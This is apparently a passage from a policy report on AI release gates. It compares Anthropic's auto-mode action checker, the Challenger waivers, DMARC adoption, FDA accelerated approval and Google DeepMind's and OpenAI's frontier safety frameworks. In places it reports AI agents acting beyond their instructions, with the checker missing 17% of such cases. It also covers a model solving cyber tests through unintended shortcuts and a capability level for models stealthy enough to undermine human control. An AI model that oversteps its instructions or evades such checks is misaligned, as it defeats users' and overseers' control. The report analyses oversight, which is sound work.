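Anthropic has responded by asking users for approval less often. In "auto mode", a language model checks most risky actions and allows or blocks them. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user. Auto mode became the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan.

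This is similar to Google's approach to compiler warnings, but a mistaken block does less harm because the agent can try something else. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier version, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about five blocks in six would be false alarms. A person who had to deal with each block might soon stop trusting the check.

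The check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users of AI agents approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to replace some approval prompts with supervision at moments they choose.

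Another way to reduce prompts is to let users set rules in advance. A second group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. When asked about an action that went beyond the task, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the group that was asked about every action.

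In the group with rules, 148 of the 245 unrequested actions went ahead. A person had approved 133 of those, so asking only delayed them. Some approvals may have been reasonable, however. All 31 participants who saw a request to phone the airport and confirm a flight approved it, and many travellers would be glad of the call even though they hadn't asked for it.

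## How waivers and temporary conditions become permanent

People often stop noticing a warning they have seen many times, but a team can also examine a warning carefully each time and still drift into accepting it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this drift the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The drift happens when a group notices something unexpected, finds a reason to accept it, and uses that decision as the starting point for the next one, until the problem looks normal to everyone involved.

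### Six waivers in a row

The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings to seal each joint. The second ring was a backup for the first, and engineers did not expect hot gas to reach either one. In its 1986 report, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced how NASA and Thiokol, which built the boosters, responded when hot gas did reach the rings.

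After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had burned 0.053 inches into one ring. Nobody logged the damage in the problem-tracking system at Marshall, the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, or raised it at the top-level review before the next flight. A year later, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint flexed under pressure. NASA's rules required a working backup, so in March 1983 a headquarters official signed a waiver. Two NASA managers said the waiver was meant to let the next flight go ahead a week later, but the official denied this.

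More damage appeared in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held in a laboratory test. That left a margin of about 5%, and Marshall recorded that the problem did not constrain future launches. Engineers now expected some damage, so each ring that stayed within the limit seemed to confirm their analysis.

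Damage on a flight in April 1985 exceeded the limit. One ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas damaged the backup ring too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint. By Marshall's own definition, the constraint was supposed to block launches until someone resolved the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight.

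Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He told the Commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest data and checking that the damage was still within past experience. Five of the six flights showed signs of hot gas at a nozzle joint, but all six returned safely.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. A safe return is only weak evidence that the seals can cope. Challenger's last launch followed 24 shuttle flights without a disaster. Even if all those flights had been alike, that record would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight.

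Some launches were much colder than others. The night before Challenger's launch, managers looked at temperature but compared only the flights with damaged rings, and they saw no pattern. The Commission included the undamaged flights and found that damage had occurred on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F. An AI team that studies only the runs in which its agent failed could miss a pattern in the same way.

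Mulloy's constraint also didn't cover the joint that failed on Challenger. It applied to the nozzle joints, and the failure was in a field joint, which connects two segments of the booster. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that the April damage had disproved the analysis for the nozzle joints and should have cast doubt on the similar analysis for the field joints.

In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, wrote a memo giving 17 reasons to close the O-ring problem, although the company was still looking for a fix. Asked why, he told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January, staff marked the problem closed, which Mulloy called an error. As a result, the constraint did not come up at Challenger's readiness review, and the shuttle launched on 28 January with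 no waiver on record.

### Did anyone break the rules?

Vaughan began by looking for misconduct and treated broken rules as a sign of it. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her conclusion that the apparent violations, including the waivers, had followed NASA's procedures. According to Psych Safety's summary of her book, nobody knowingly put lives at risk.

Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why each decision seemed reasonable at the time. A flight with damage often preceded one with less or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some incidents were so unusual that engineers did not expect them to recur, while others became so common that they seemed part of normal operation. NASA did stop flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct. The drift affected ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to withstand, the kind that get a middle verdict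 at a release gate.

The Rogers Commission put more of the blame on managers. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials. Mulloy had the authority to sign the waivers, but the Commission also found that Marshall broke a rule by not reporting this launch constraint to the next level of shuttle management, in Houston.

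Vaughan attributes the gaps in senior officials' knowledge to "structural secrecy", meaning that each level of review depended on the level below for information. In February 1985, for example, an 18-page analysis warned that cold weather made leaks more likely. By the time it reached the top-level review, it was a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. That could happen without anyone intending to hide the risk, but it does not excuse the missing report to Houston.

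The investigation of the shuttle Columbia, which NASA lost in 2003 after foam struck its wing, found a very similar pattern. This is weaker support for Vaughan's theory than it looks, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the investigators' report that compares the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA listed 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than 36% of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

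### Monitoring that never ends

Two accidents are too few to show how often temporary arrangements become permanent. Email security provides better evidence because anyone can look up the settings a domain owner has chosen.

Forging the sender's address on an email is easy. A standard called DMARC lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publish an instruction for how receiving servers should handle messages that fail an identity check: deliver them as usual ("none"), treat them as spam ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject"). The owner can also ask for reports of failures. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with a temporary monitoring stage that uses "none" and reports, fixing any legitimate mail that fails, and then moving to "reject".

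A study checked 100,000 popular domains every day from April to December 2025. At the start, 55% had a valid DMARC record, and 51.2% of those records gave recipients no protection. For nearly a third of the records without protection, the owners had not requested reports, so they were not even monitoring.

Another 19,625 domains collected reports but offered no protection, a setup the researchers recommend for beginners. Eight months later, only about 11% of them had moved to quarantining or rejecting forged mail while keeping the reports. At that rate, half of them would take nearly four years to switch. Some owners had probably started recently and had good reason to wait, but many seem to have stopped at the first step.

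Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, found a similar result in a larger sample in July 2026. Of 458,467 domains with a DMARC record, 46.9% enforced it, down 0.44 percentage points in 30 days. In 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring DMARC from anyone who sent their users bulk mail, but they accepted a record set to "none". Berezin argues that many domain owners did the minimum and stopped. The most common record, on 58,064 domains, is a bare "none" with no address for reports.

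Owners have understandable reasons for stopping there. One reader who runs mail servers for family told Berezin that stricter settings might make delivery problems worse, and that they had no time to process the reports. An owner who enforces DMARC risks losing legitimate mail, while much of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise receive forgeries.

Temporary settings have also become permanent with Content Security Policy, a web standard that restricts what a page can load. *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026) cites a study of 10,000 highly ranked websites between 2012 and 2018, in which 56% of the sites with a policy never moved it out of report-only mode.

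A team that introduces an agent gate in "observe" or "audit" mode could easily leave it in that mode for years because nobody decided when the trial should end. Meanwhile, the gate would collect results without stopping a release.

### Drugs approved before the final evidence

Accelerated approval in the United States comes with stronger obligations. Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease on early signs of benefit, such as shrinking tumours. While the drug is on sale, the manufacturer must run a confirmatory trial to show that patients actually benefit.

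*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that 104 of the 278 applications approved by the end of 2021 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date. In four cases the trials were between five and nearly 12 years late. The inspector general estimated that public insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with late trials between 2018 and 2021.

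A separate study looked at trials required between 2012 and July 2021. According to HCPLive, manufacturers took a median of 3.5 years after approval to complete a trial, so drugs were typically sold for that long before the evidence arrived. Of 100 trials that manufacturers had completed or should have completed by September 2021, 54 were late. Half of the late trials had been finished by then, a median of one year after the deadline. Eglovitch (2023) reports in *Study* that manufacturers faced few consequences for the delays.

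It is harder to say how many drugs failed their trials. Manufacturers or the FDA had withdrawn 13% of the 278 approvals, with half of those withdrawals since January 2021, but a withdrawal can have causes other than a failed trial. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* gives a more recent count of 14 accelerated approvals. One had become a full approval, three had been withdrawn for various reasons, and ten were still pending.

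Late trials may also be a sign of problems with the drug itself. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 102 cancer approvals that became permanent. The change took longer for drugs with low benefit or safety concerns at the start, and less time for drugs with high benefit in the confirmatory trial. If AI releases follow the same pattern, the conditions that stay open longest will tend to matter most.

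Even so, these conditions worked much better than monitoring did in email. By the end of 2021, 174 of the 278 applications, or 63%, had no confirmatory trial outstanding. Drug manufacturers have a specific task, an agreed date and a regulator, and most domain owners have none of these. The two fields differ in too many other ways to tell which of these explains the better result.

A law passed in December 2022 made it easier for the FDA to withdraw an approval when a trial fails. The old withdrawal process was long and legally constrained, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*. The new process is more streamlined and gives manufacturers a quicker appeal. The FDA published detailed procedures for it in December 2024. But the FDA still has to start the process, because an approval does not lapse when a trial is late.

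In January 2025, the inspector general still called the confirmatory trial a safeguard "limited in execution." Pharmacy Times (2025) reports that the FDA agreed to keep better records of its dealings with manufacturers, but did not agree to clearer guidelines on when staff should consult its council on accelerated approvals.

### What a condition needs

These cases suggest five things to settle before approving a conditional release. The evidence is indirect because none of the studies compares similar conditions with and without these things settled.

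Someone has to own the work. According to BioPharma Dive, changes in drug ownership and in the standard of care were among the biggest causes of late trials. It also helps if the owner has the means to do it. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a proposal for Chile's cyber rules, says that Britain's Mail Check service is widely credited with the rapid spread of DMARC among government domains. The service collects and interprets DMARC reports, which is the most expensive step. Mulloy's case shows that a named owner is not enough, since he imposed the constraint and then waived it himself. Someone other than the owner should decide whether the work is finished.

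The work also needs a deadline. The drug figures show that people often miss deadlines when missing them has little consequence, though the figures can't show how late the trials would have been without one. A deadline can also lead people to close a problem without fixing it, as happened when Marshall pushed to clear old problems. The record should therefore state what evidence would show that the work is finished.

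Next, the team has to decide what happens if nobody acts. In both email and drug approval, nothing changes by default, and many conditions have stayed open for years. A release condition could instead switch off a function or restore a safer version unless someone confirms that the work is done. None of these cases includes such an automatic reversal, so there is no direct evidence that it works. It could also cause harm, as the near-hard stop in the Philadelphia drug trial did when it delayed treatment. The team should choose a default whose consequences it can accept.

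The permission to release needs its own expiry date, slightly later than the deadline for the work. The closest evidence comes from NASA's clean-up of space shuttle waivers after the Columbia accident. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) reports that a two-year review cut the number from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Many of the old waivers were duplicates or concerned parts that no longer flew. Expiry dates would have forced someone to look at them sooner. The review made the real problems easier to see, but the article gives no evidence that it made flights safer.

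Finally, a second waiver for the same cause should go to a higher authority outside the project. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board went further and recommended an independent technical authority for all waivers. It pointed to the US Navy's submarine programmes, where managers responsible for cost and schedule do not control technical requirements or waivers. It also cited the Aerospace Corporation, an independent body that checks US Air Force rockets before launch. Launches involving the corporation failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. The rockets and missions also differed, so independent checks may explain only part of the gap.

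A higher authority also needs its own access to the evidence. The four tiers of NASA's readiness review approved flights with damaged seals because each relied on the same analysis from below. The Rogers Commission found that no safety representative took part in the teleconference on the eve of the Challenger launch. Whoever decides on a second waiver should therefore see the full test results and hear from someone who objected to the first.

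### A specimen warning record

The invented record below is for an online shop's agent that handles refunds. It uses the 95% and 80% cut-offs from Luong Tuan and Sanyal's scheme.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release | Refund agent, version 3.2 |
| Verdict | Conditional |
| Test result | 184 of 200 tasks correct (92%, with a 95% interval of 87% to 95%); full logs attached |
| Cause | In 12 of the 16 failures, the agent paid a refund above £100 without checking that the goods had come back |
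| Where else this could happen | Gift-card credits, which use the same check and which nobody has tested |
| Earlier waivers for this cause | One, for version 3.1, signed by the product manager on 2 November 2026 |
| Decision | Release with a limit, 7 December 2026 |
| Decided by | Head of operational risk, because this is the second waiver |
| Objection | The test lead wanted to hold the release until the repair was ready |
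| Limit | The payment system holds every refund or gift-card credit above £100 until a member of staff approves it |
| Owner | R. Osei, payments engineering (deputy: L. Brandt) |
| Work due by 15 January 2027 | Repair the check, then pass at least 190 of 200 new tasks with no unchecked payment above £100 |
| Permission expires | 29 January 2027 |
| If nobody acts | On 29 January the release software switches off the agent's refund function, and staff handle refunds |
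| Stop early if | Any payment above £100 goes out without approval |
| Who can close it | Head of operational risk, after seeing the new test results |

The limit is in the payment system, so it still applies if the agent makes the same mistake again. Staff could become careless about approving the held payments, as many of Anthropic's testers did when approving commands, so the shop should occasionally insert a refund that staff should refuse.

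Ride's question about the second kind of joint prompted the entry on gift cards. A team that has found a fault in one place should ask where else the same cause could produce one, and extend the limit until it has an answer.

If the owner misses the January deadline, the shop has two weeks to decide what to do before the function switches off. An extension would be a third waiver for the same cause, so someone senior to the head of operational risk would have to approve it.

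### What an auditor can measure

An auditor with a year of such records can check whether verdicts between pass and fail are changing anything. Suppose 40 releases received warnings, and the company changed or restricted 12 of them, cleared 8 after more tests, and released 20 unchanged under waivers.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that led to a change | Releases changed or restricted, divided by all warnings | 12 of 40 (30%) |
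| Repeated waivers | Waivers with the same cause as an earlier one, divided by all waivers | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Age of open conditions | Days since each condition began, and the share past its deadline | Median 70 days, oldest 310; 6 of 15 overdue |
| Cut-offs changed after a warning | Cut-offs loosened within 30 days of a warning, and releases that passed only because of it | 2 cut-offs, 5 releases |

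The first figure, like a hospital's override rate, is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the warnings were correct, so someone independent should check a sample of the unchanged releases.

Loosening a cut-off can also inflate the first figure, the share of warnings that led to a change. The five releases that passed under looser cut-offs drew no warning, so they are not counted in the 40 warnings. If the auditor applies the old cut-offs, there are 45 warnings and the share falls to 27%.

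Repeated waivers are probably the clearest sign of drift. Five of Mulloy's six waivers repeated an earlier one. However, an auditor may miss a repeat if two teams describe the same cause differently, for example as "refund error" and "missing returns check". Duplicate paperwork can also inflate the count. Kelly notes that a single type of problem on the shuttle could produce hundreds of waivers, so the auditor should count separate causes as well as documents.

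The age of open conditions is the easiest measure to manipulate. Marshall's figures would have improved on 23 January 1986, when staff marked the O-ring problem closed. An auditor should therefore pick some closed conditions and look for evidence that justified closing them. Adding many new conditions also lowers the median age, so the oldest ones should be listed separately.

Percentages will not mean much at a frontier developer with around ten releases a year. The auditor can instead list every warning with its cause and outcome, and check whether the developer responded differently when a warning recurred. Google DeepMind's cyber alerts, for example, recurred for successive Gemini models.

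## Google DeepMind: alert thresholds and critical capability levels

Four Gemini models had reached Google's cyber alert threshold by February 2026, and Google released all four. This did not break the company's rules, because the alert is meant to give Google time to prepare for a later, more dangerous model. Whether the alert was useful depends on what Google did with that time. In October 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, although it could not rule out that the model had two of the dangerous abilities its alerts were meant to warn about.

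### The thresholds and what each one requires

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1 of a policy that dates from May 2024. The company calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". Without safeguards, a model at one of these levels could add to the risk of severe harm. To set a level, the company works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, manipulating people, and speeding up or automating AI research.

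Google looks for models near these levels with "early warning evaluations", which test for the abilities an attacker would need. It does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, and repeats it for a later version only if that version is materially more capable. Google can also skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers if it judges that the release would be acceptable even if the model had reached a critical level.

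The alert threshold below a critical level can combine test scores with expert opinion, and the framework gives no figures for the threshold or the critical level. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), if a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. As the earlier arithmetic showed, this assumption holds only if the safety buffer is larger than the progress between tests.

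Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added "tracked capability levels", which mark a risk of harm that is "significant" but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons. The other covers a model with enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Version 3.1 has no tracked level for cyberattacks.

| Line | What crossing it means | What Google does |
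|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | A model may reach the critical level before the next assessment | Assesses how close the model is and prepares a response plan |
| Tracked level | Without safeguards, the model could add to the risk of significant harm | Checks that safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable |
| Critical level | Without safeguards, the model could add to the risk of severe harm | Makes the same check, supported by a safety case |

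A safety case is an assessable argument that the developer has reduced a severe risk to an acceptable level. None of the three thresholds rules out a release. A model that reaches only the alert threshold counts as acceptable to release. At a tracked or critical level, any release outside Google is blocked until the "appropriate governance function" within the company approves it.

The framework does not identify that person or group. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises this gap. The framework does not specify who can block a release, what happens when internal teams disagree, or when outside experts will take part. The commentary also points out that the tracked and critical levels for CBRN weapons differ mainly in the words "significant" and "severe", and that the framework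 does not explain how the two words differ in practice.

Google can also consider other companies' models when deciding whether a misuse risk is acceptable. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. Google acknowledges a version of this problem, arguing that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them.

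### When the response is to move the alert

After an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards. However, if Google judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold.

This option makes sense because a company that sets its alert threshold too low will get an alert with every release, and the hospital studies suggest that staff may then stop paying attention. Google can also lower the threshold, or test more often, if models are improving faster than it expected.

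The danger is that Google may respond to an alert only by raising the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 of 12 hacking challenges. A model solves 6, experts conclude that it could not carry out a serious attack, and the company raises the threshold to 9. Even if the experts were right, the next model could solve 8 challenges and be closer to the critical level without triggering an alert. The framework does not commit Google to publishing such a change or to having an outsider check it.

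### The cyber alert, release by release

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published on 1 August 2025, reports that Deep Think, a version that does more reasoning, reached it too. By then, Google had put safeguards in place and was testing more often. The table shows what Google published about Deep Think and later models.

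| Model | Published cyber results | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | 4 of 12 hard challenges | Alert reached, below critical level | Safeguards and more frequent tests |
| 3 Pro, November 2025 | 11 of 12 older hard challenges, 0 of 13 newer ones | Alert reached, below critical level | Safeguards continued, harder tests introduced |
| 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Stronger than 3 Pro, no scores | Alert reached, below critical level | Extra tests, safeguards continued |
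| 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | No scores | Below critical level | Extra tests |
| 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | No scores | Below critical level | Extra tests, stronger safeguards |

The older challenges each test one skill that an attacker would need, such as writing code to exploit a known weakness. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model gets between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and one success counts as solving it. A model with a 2% chance of succeeding on each attempt would solve a challenge about 18% of the time with 10 attempts and 98% of the time with 200. The number of attempts may therefore help explain why the report lists a score of 6 out of 12 for earlier Gemini 2.5 models, while Deep Think's own card lists 4.

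Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 challenges. It solved two of these through a shortcut the designers had not intended, but Google's experts counted both because they thought it could probably have solved them properly. Counting them was the cautious choice, but it left only one challenge unsolved, so the test could measure little further improvement.

Google had expected this and commissioned harder challenges from the same outside firm that helped design the old ones. The new challenges simulate whole attacks, in which the model has to find a target, break in, explore the network and break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13, and Google treated the result as confirmation that the model was below the critical level.

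The result supports that finding but does not show how far below the level the model was. A model that completed every stage but the last would get the same zero as one that failed at the start. Google called the results preliminary and did not publish the number of stages completed. If the 13 challenges were a random sample of such attacks, a model that scored zero could still, at 95% confidence, be able to complete up to about a fifth of all such attacks.

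Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than 3 Pro and again reached the alert threshold but not the critical capability level. The model card gives scores for manipulation and machine learning research, but none for cyber. For more detail, it refers readers to the 3 Pro report, which came out three months earlier and so could not include the new results. Outsiders therefore know that 3.1 Pro moved closer to the critical level, but not by how much.

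The card reports one useful cyber finding, from tests of 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode. Once the testers accounted for the cost of the extra computing, the model did considerably worse in this mode than in the ordinary one. Even with a great deal of computing, the results did not suggest greater ability, so an attacker probably could not have reached the critical level just by paying for more reasoning.

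### Two later models that relied on the same assessment

Google did not fully assess its next two models with published cards. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the company relies on the results for 3.1 Pro, its most generally capable model at the time, explaining that neither Flash model was materially more capable in the areas the framework covers. Because earlier models had reached the cyber alert threshold, Google still ran extra cyber tests on both Flash models and found them below the critical level.

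Without the alert, Google might have released both Flash models with no new cyber tests beyond those it used to check for a material change.

The decision not to repeat the full assessment is harder to judge. Google DeepMind reports that 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, compared with 42.6% for 3.1 Pro. On a test of long software projects, the score rose from 12% to 49%. The framework covers AI research, so a reader might expect the 21-point gain on MLE-Bench to count as material.

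Google may still have been right that this improvement was not material. Its critical levels for AI research concern substantially speeding up progress or replacing whole teams of researchers, and a model can get much better at set engineering tasks without doing either. But the card does not explain Google's judgment. If a company decides too readily that a new model resembles the last one, it can miss that the model has reached an alert threshold, even if the threshold has not changed.

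### The biological and chemical alert that went away

Google concluded that 2.5 Pro had not reached the critical level for CBRN. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, quotes Google's finding that the model could give detailed technical knowledge but could not consistently help someone through the key bottleneck stages of making a weapon.

Deep Think's result was borderline. Google DeepMind found that the model gave useful help at some stages of some routes to harm, which was enough for an alert. The company needed further study to decide whether the model had also reached the critical capability level, and released it before finishing that study.

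Because of the middle verdict, Google promised to investigate and released the model with added safeguards to stop dangerous answers. It also monitored use of the model, restricted abusive accounts, had testers try to break through the protections, and prepared an internal safety case. The capability tests had used the model without the new safeguards, so their results show what it could do if someone got past them.

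By November, Google DeepMind had concluded that Deep Think was below the critical level, resolving the open question in less than four months. It also reported that the new model, Gemini 3 Pro, was below even the alert threshold.

Google changed the definition of the critical level between the two releases. The old definition described a model that could significantly assist a "low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols, making that actor substantially more able to cause mass casualties. The new definition covers actors with low to medium resources and applies if the model's help would add to expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind (2025) said in announcing the September 2025 revision that it had drawn on lessons from using earlier versions.

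### Better measurement or a moved line?

Google says the new framework is better calibrated to real-world harm, and there is a good case for this. A model can correctly describe a laboratory procedure to someone who lacks the materials and practical skill to carry it out. In that case, a test of the model's knowledge would overstate the danger.

For 3 Pro, experts worked through attack scenarios stage by stage and compared the model's help with what they could find on the web. In biology, chemistry and radiology, the help mostly saved time, and the answers lacked important details. The nuclear answers were generally accurate and usable but contained little new information. Google also considered early results from a randomised laboratory trial in which Panoplia Laboratories compared novices using language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices using only the internet. Google concluded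 that none of this evidence showed enough extra help to meet the new definition.

The new definition is also stricter in one respect, because it includes people with medium resources. A model that helped only such people could now reach the critical level.

Some evidence also supports the less favourable reading, that Google made the alert harder to reach. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have had at least as much knowledge of biology as Deep Think. It scored notably higher on questions about cloning DNA and about the same on questions about troubleshooting virology lab work. Yet Deep Think reached the alert and 3 Pro did not. Google revised the framework about seven weeks after it released Deep Think, and the new standard depends on estimates of expected harm that Google calls highly uncertain.

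To separate a change in the models from a change in the standard, an outsider would need results for both models under both versions. Google has published only half of them:

| | Alert under the earlier framework | Alert under the revised framework |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reached | Not published |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not published | Not reached |

If Deep Think was also below the revised alert threshold, the change in the standard would explain the different verdicts. Readers would then know that they had to judge whether that change was justified. As with the loosened cut-offs discussed earlier, the simplest remedy is to report results under both the old and new thresholds for at least one release.

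Better measurement is a more convincing explanation for the critical level result than for the alert result. Google DeepMind reports that further analysis found Deep Think had not reached the critical level, and it describes this analysis separately from the results under the revised framework, so the model may have been below the old critical level too. For the alert, Google has published neither the old threshold nor the new one, so outsiders cannot check how much it changed.

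The change made less practical difference than it might have, because Google kept CBRN safeguards on 3 Pro as a precaution. It did the same for 3.1 Pro. In November, Google described 3 Pro's CBRN information as accurate and "occasionally actionable". In February, it described 3.1 Pro's as "highly accurate and actionable", though still without enough detail on the critical stages. 3.1 Pro remained below the alert threshold.

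### Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Argon first to vetted cyber defenders (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*) and then to everyone on 13 October, the date of *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Google could not rule out that the model had reached the biological and cyber critical capability levels, and released it with safety cases.

A "cannot rule out" verdict requires more of Google DeepMind than an alert does. The company explained in 2025 that it allows a margin for the limits of its tests and of its understanding of possible attacks. If it cannot show that a model is below a critical level, it gives the model this label and applies the corresponding safeguards. Uncertainty therefore leads to safeguards, whereas in the Spinnaker example a noisy measurement allowed a new version to pass.

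The argument then moves from the model's capabilities to its safeguards. A safety case has to show that the model rarely gives useful answers to dangerous requests, even when people try to trick it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on how much of the danger the safeguards cover and how well they resist such attempts, for cyber as well as chemical and biological harm. It also assesses the tracked levels. The two Flash cards had not mentioned these levels, although both cards came out after Google introduced them.

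A safety case can be a sound basis for release, since a capable model with strong safeguards may be safer than a weaker one with none. But Google both writes the safety case and decides whether to accept it, and the framework lets it count rival models' weaknesses in its favour. The quality of the decision therefore depends heavily on who at Google can reject a safety case, which the framework does not disclose.

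### Did the alerts buy preparation?

For cyber, the alert threshold probably gave Google useful time to prepare. At least 14 months passed between the first alert and Argon. In that time Google tested more often, replaced a test that had become too easy, and kept safeguards on models that were still below the critical level. In April 2026 it raised the recommended standard for protecting the weights of models that reach a misuse critical level, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. In July it strengthened its cyber and CBRN safeguards against attempts to bypass them. If Google had first looked for the danger when it tested Argon, it would have had to do much of this in a hurry.

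Google explicitly links the extra testing to the alert, but it could have raised its security standard or improved its safeguards for other reasons. The preparation was also unfinished in July 2026, about a year after the first alert, when Google DeepMind still listed resistance to such attempts among 3.6 Flash's known limitations.

The alert system looks weaker in the biological case. Google assumed that if one model stayed below the alert threshold, the next would not reach the critical level before another regular test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the CBRN alert threshold in February 2026. In July, Google still relied on that assessment for 3.6 Flash, and three months later it could not rule out the critical level for Argon. The published record contains no CBRN alert in between.

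The published CBRN results went from "below the alert" to "cannot rule out the critical level", with no result at the alert threshold in between. This does not prove that the buffer failed. Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the critical level, but it did not find that it had. Google also tests models during development, so an unfinished version of Argon may have given it an earlier warning. Either the buffer was too small for the progress Google made in those eight months, or the warning came from tests it did not publish.

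Google still had a head start because it had kept CBRN safeguards on its models after the alert ended, though its rules did not require them for a model below the alert threshold. If it had removed them when 3 Pro fell below the revised threshold, it would have had to rebuild them for Argon.

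## OpenAI: from a Medium rating to precautionary High

OpenAI also used to have a rating, Medium, below the level that called for stronger safeguards. A Medium rating required nothing of OpenAI, whereas Google must prepare when a model reaches its alert threshold. OpenAI dropped the Medium rating in 2025 and has since usually treated models with borderline results as if they had crossed the next threshold up.

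### Four ratings, one of which did little

OpenAI (2023) adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Under it, the company rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical for cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously, first without safeguards and then with them. OpenAI could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was High or below.

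In the CBRN category, even a Medium rating meant that a model gave existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. In cybersecurity, it could mean that a model more than halved the time a skilled attacker needed for key tasks.

OpenAI gave GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 an overall rating of Medium and released all of them. GPT-4o received that rating because of its score for persuasion. Deep research was the first to reach Medium in cybersecurity. OpenAI could release a model rated Medium without meeting extra requirements, because the stricter security rules began at High.

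Medium was useful only as a target for more dangerous models. If a model rated High without safeguards, OpenAI could train it to refuse dangerous requests, or offer it only to trusted users, and then test it again. If it scored Medium the second time, OpenAI could release it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) later called re-running capability tests on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach", probably because a model may refuse a test question and still answer it when a user words it differently.

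### What the April 2025 revision kept

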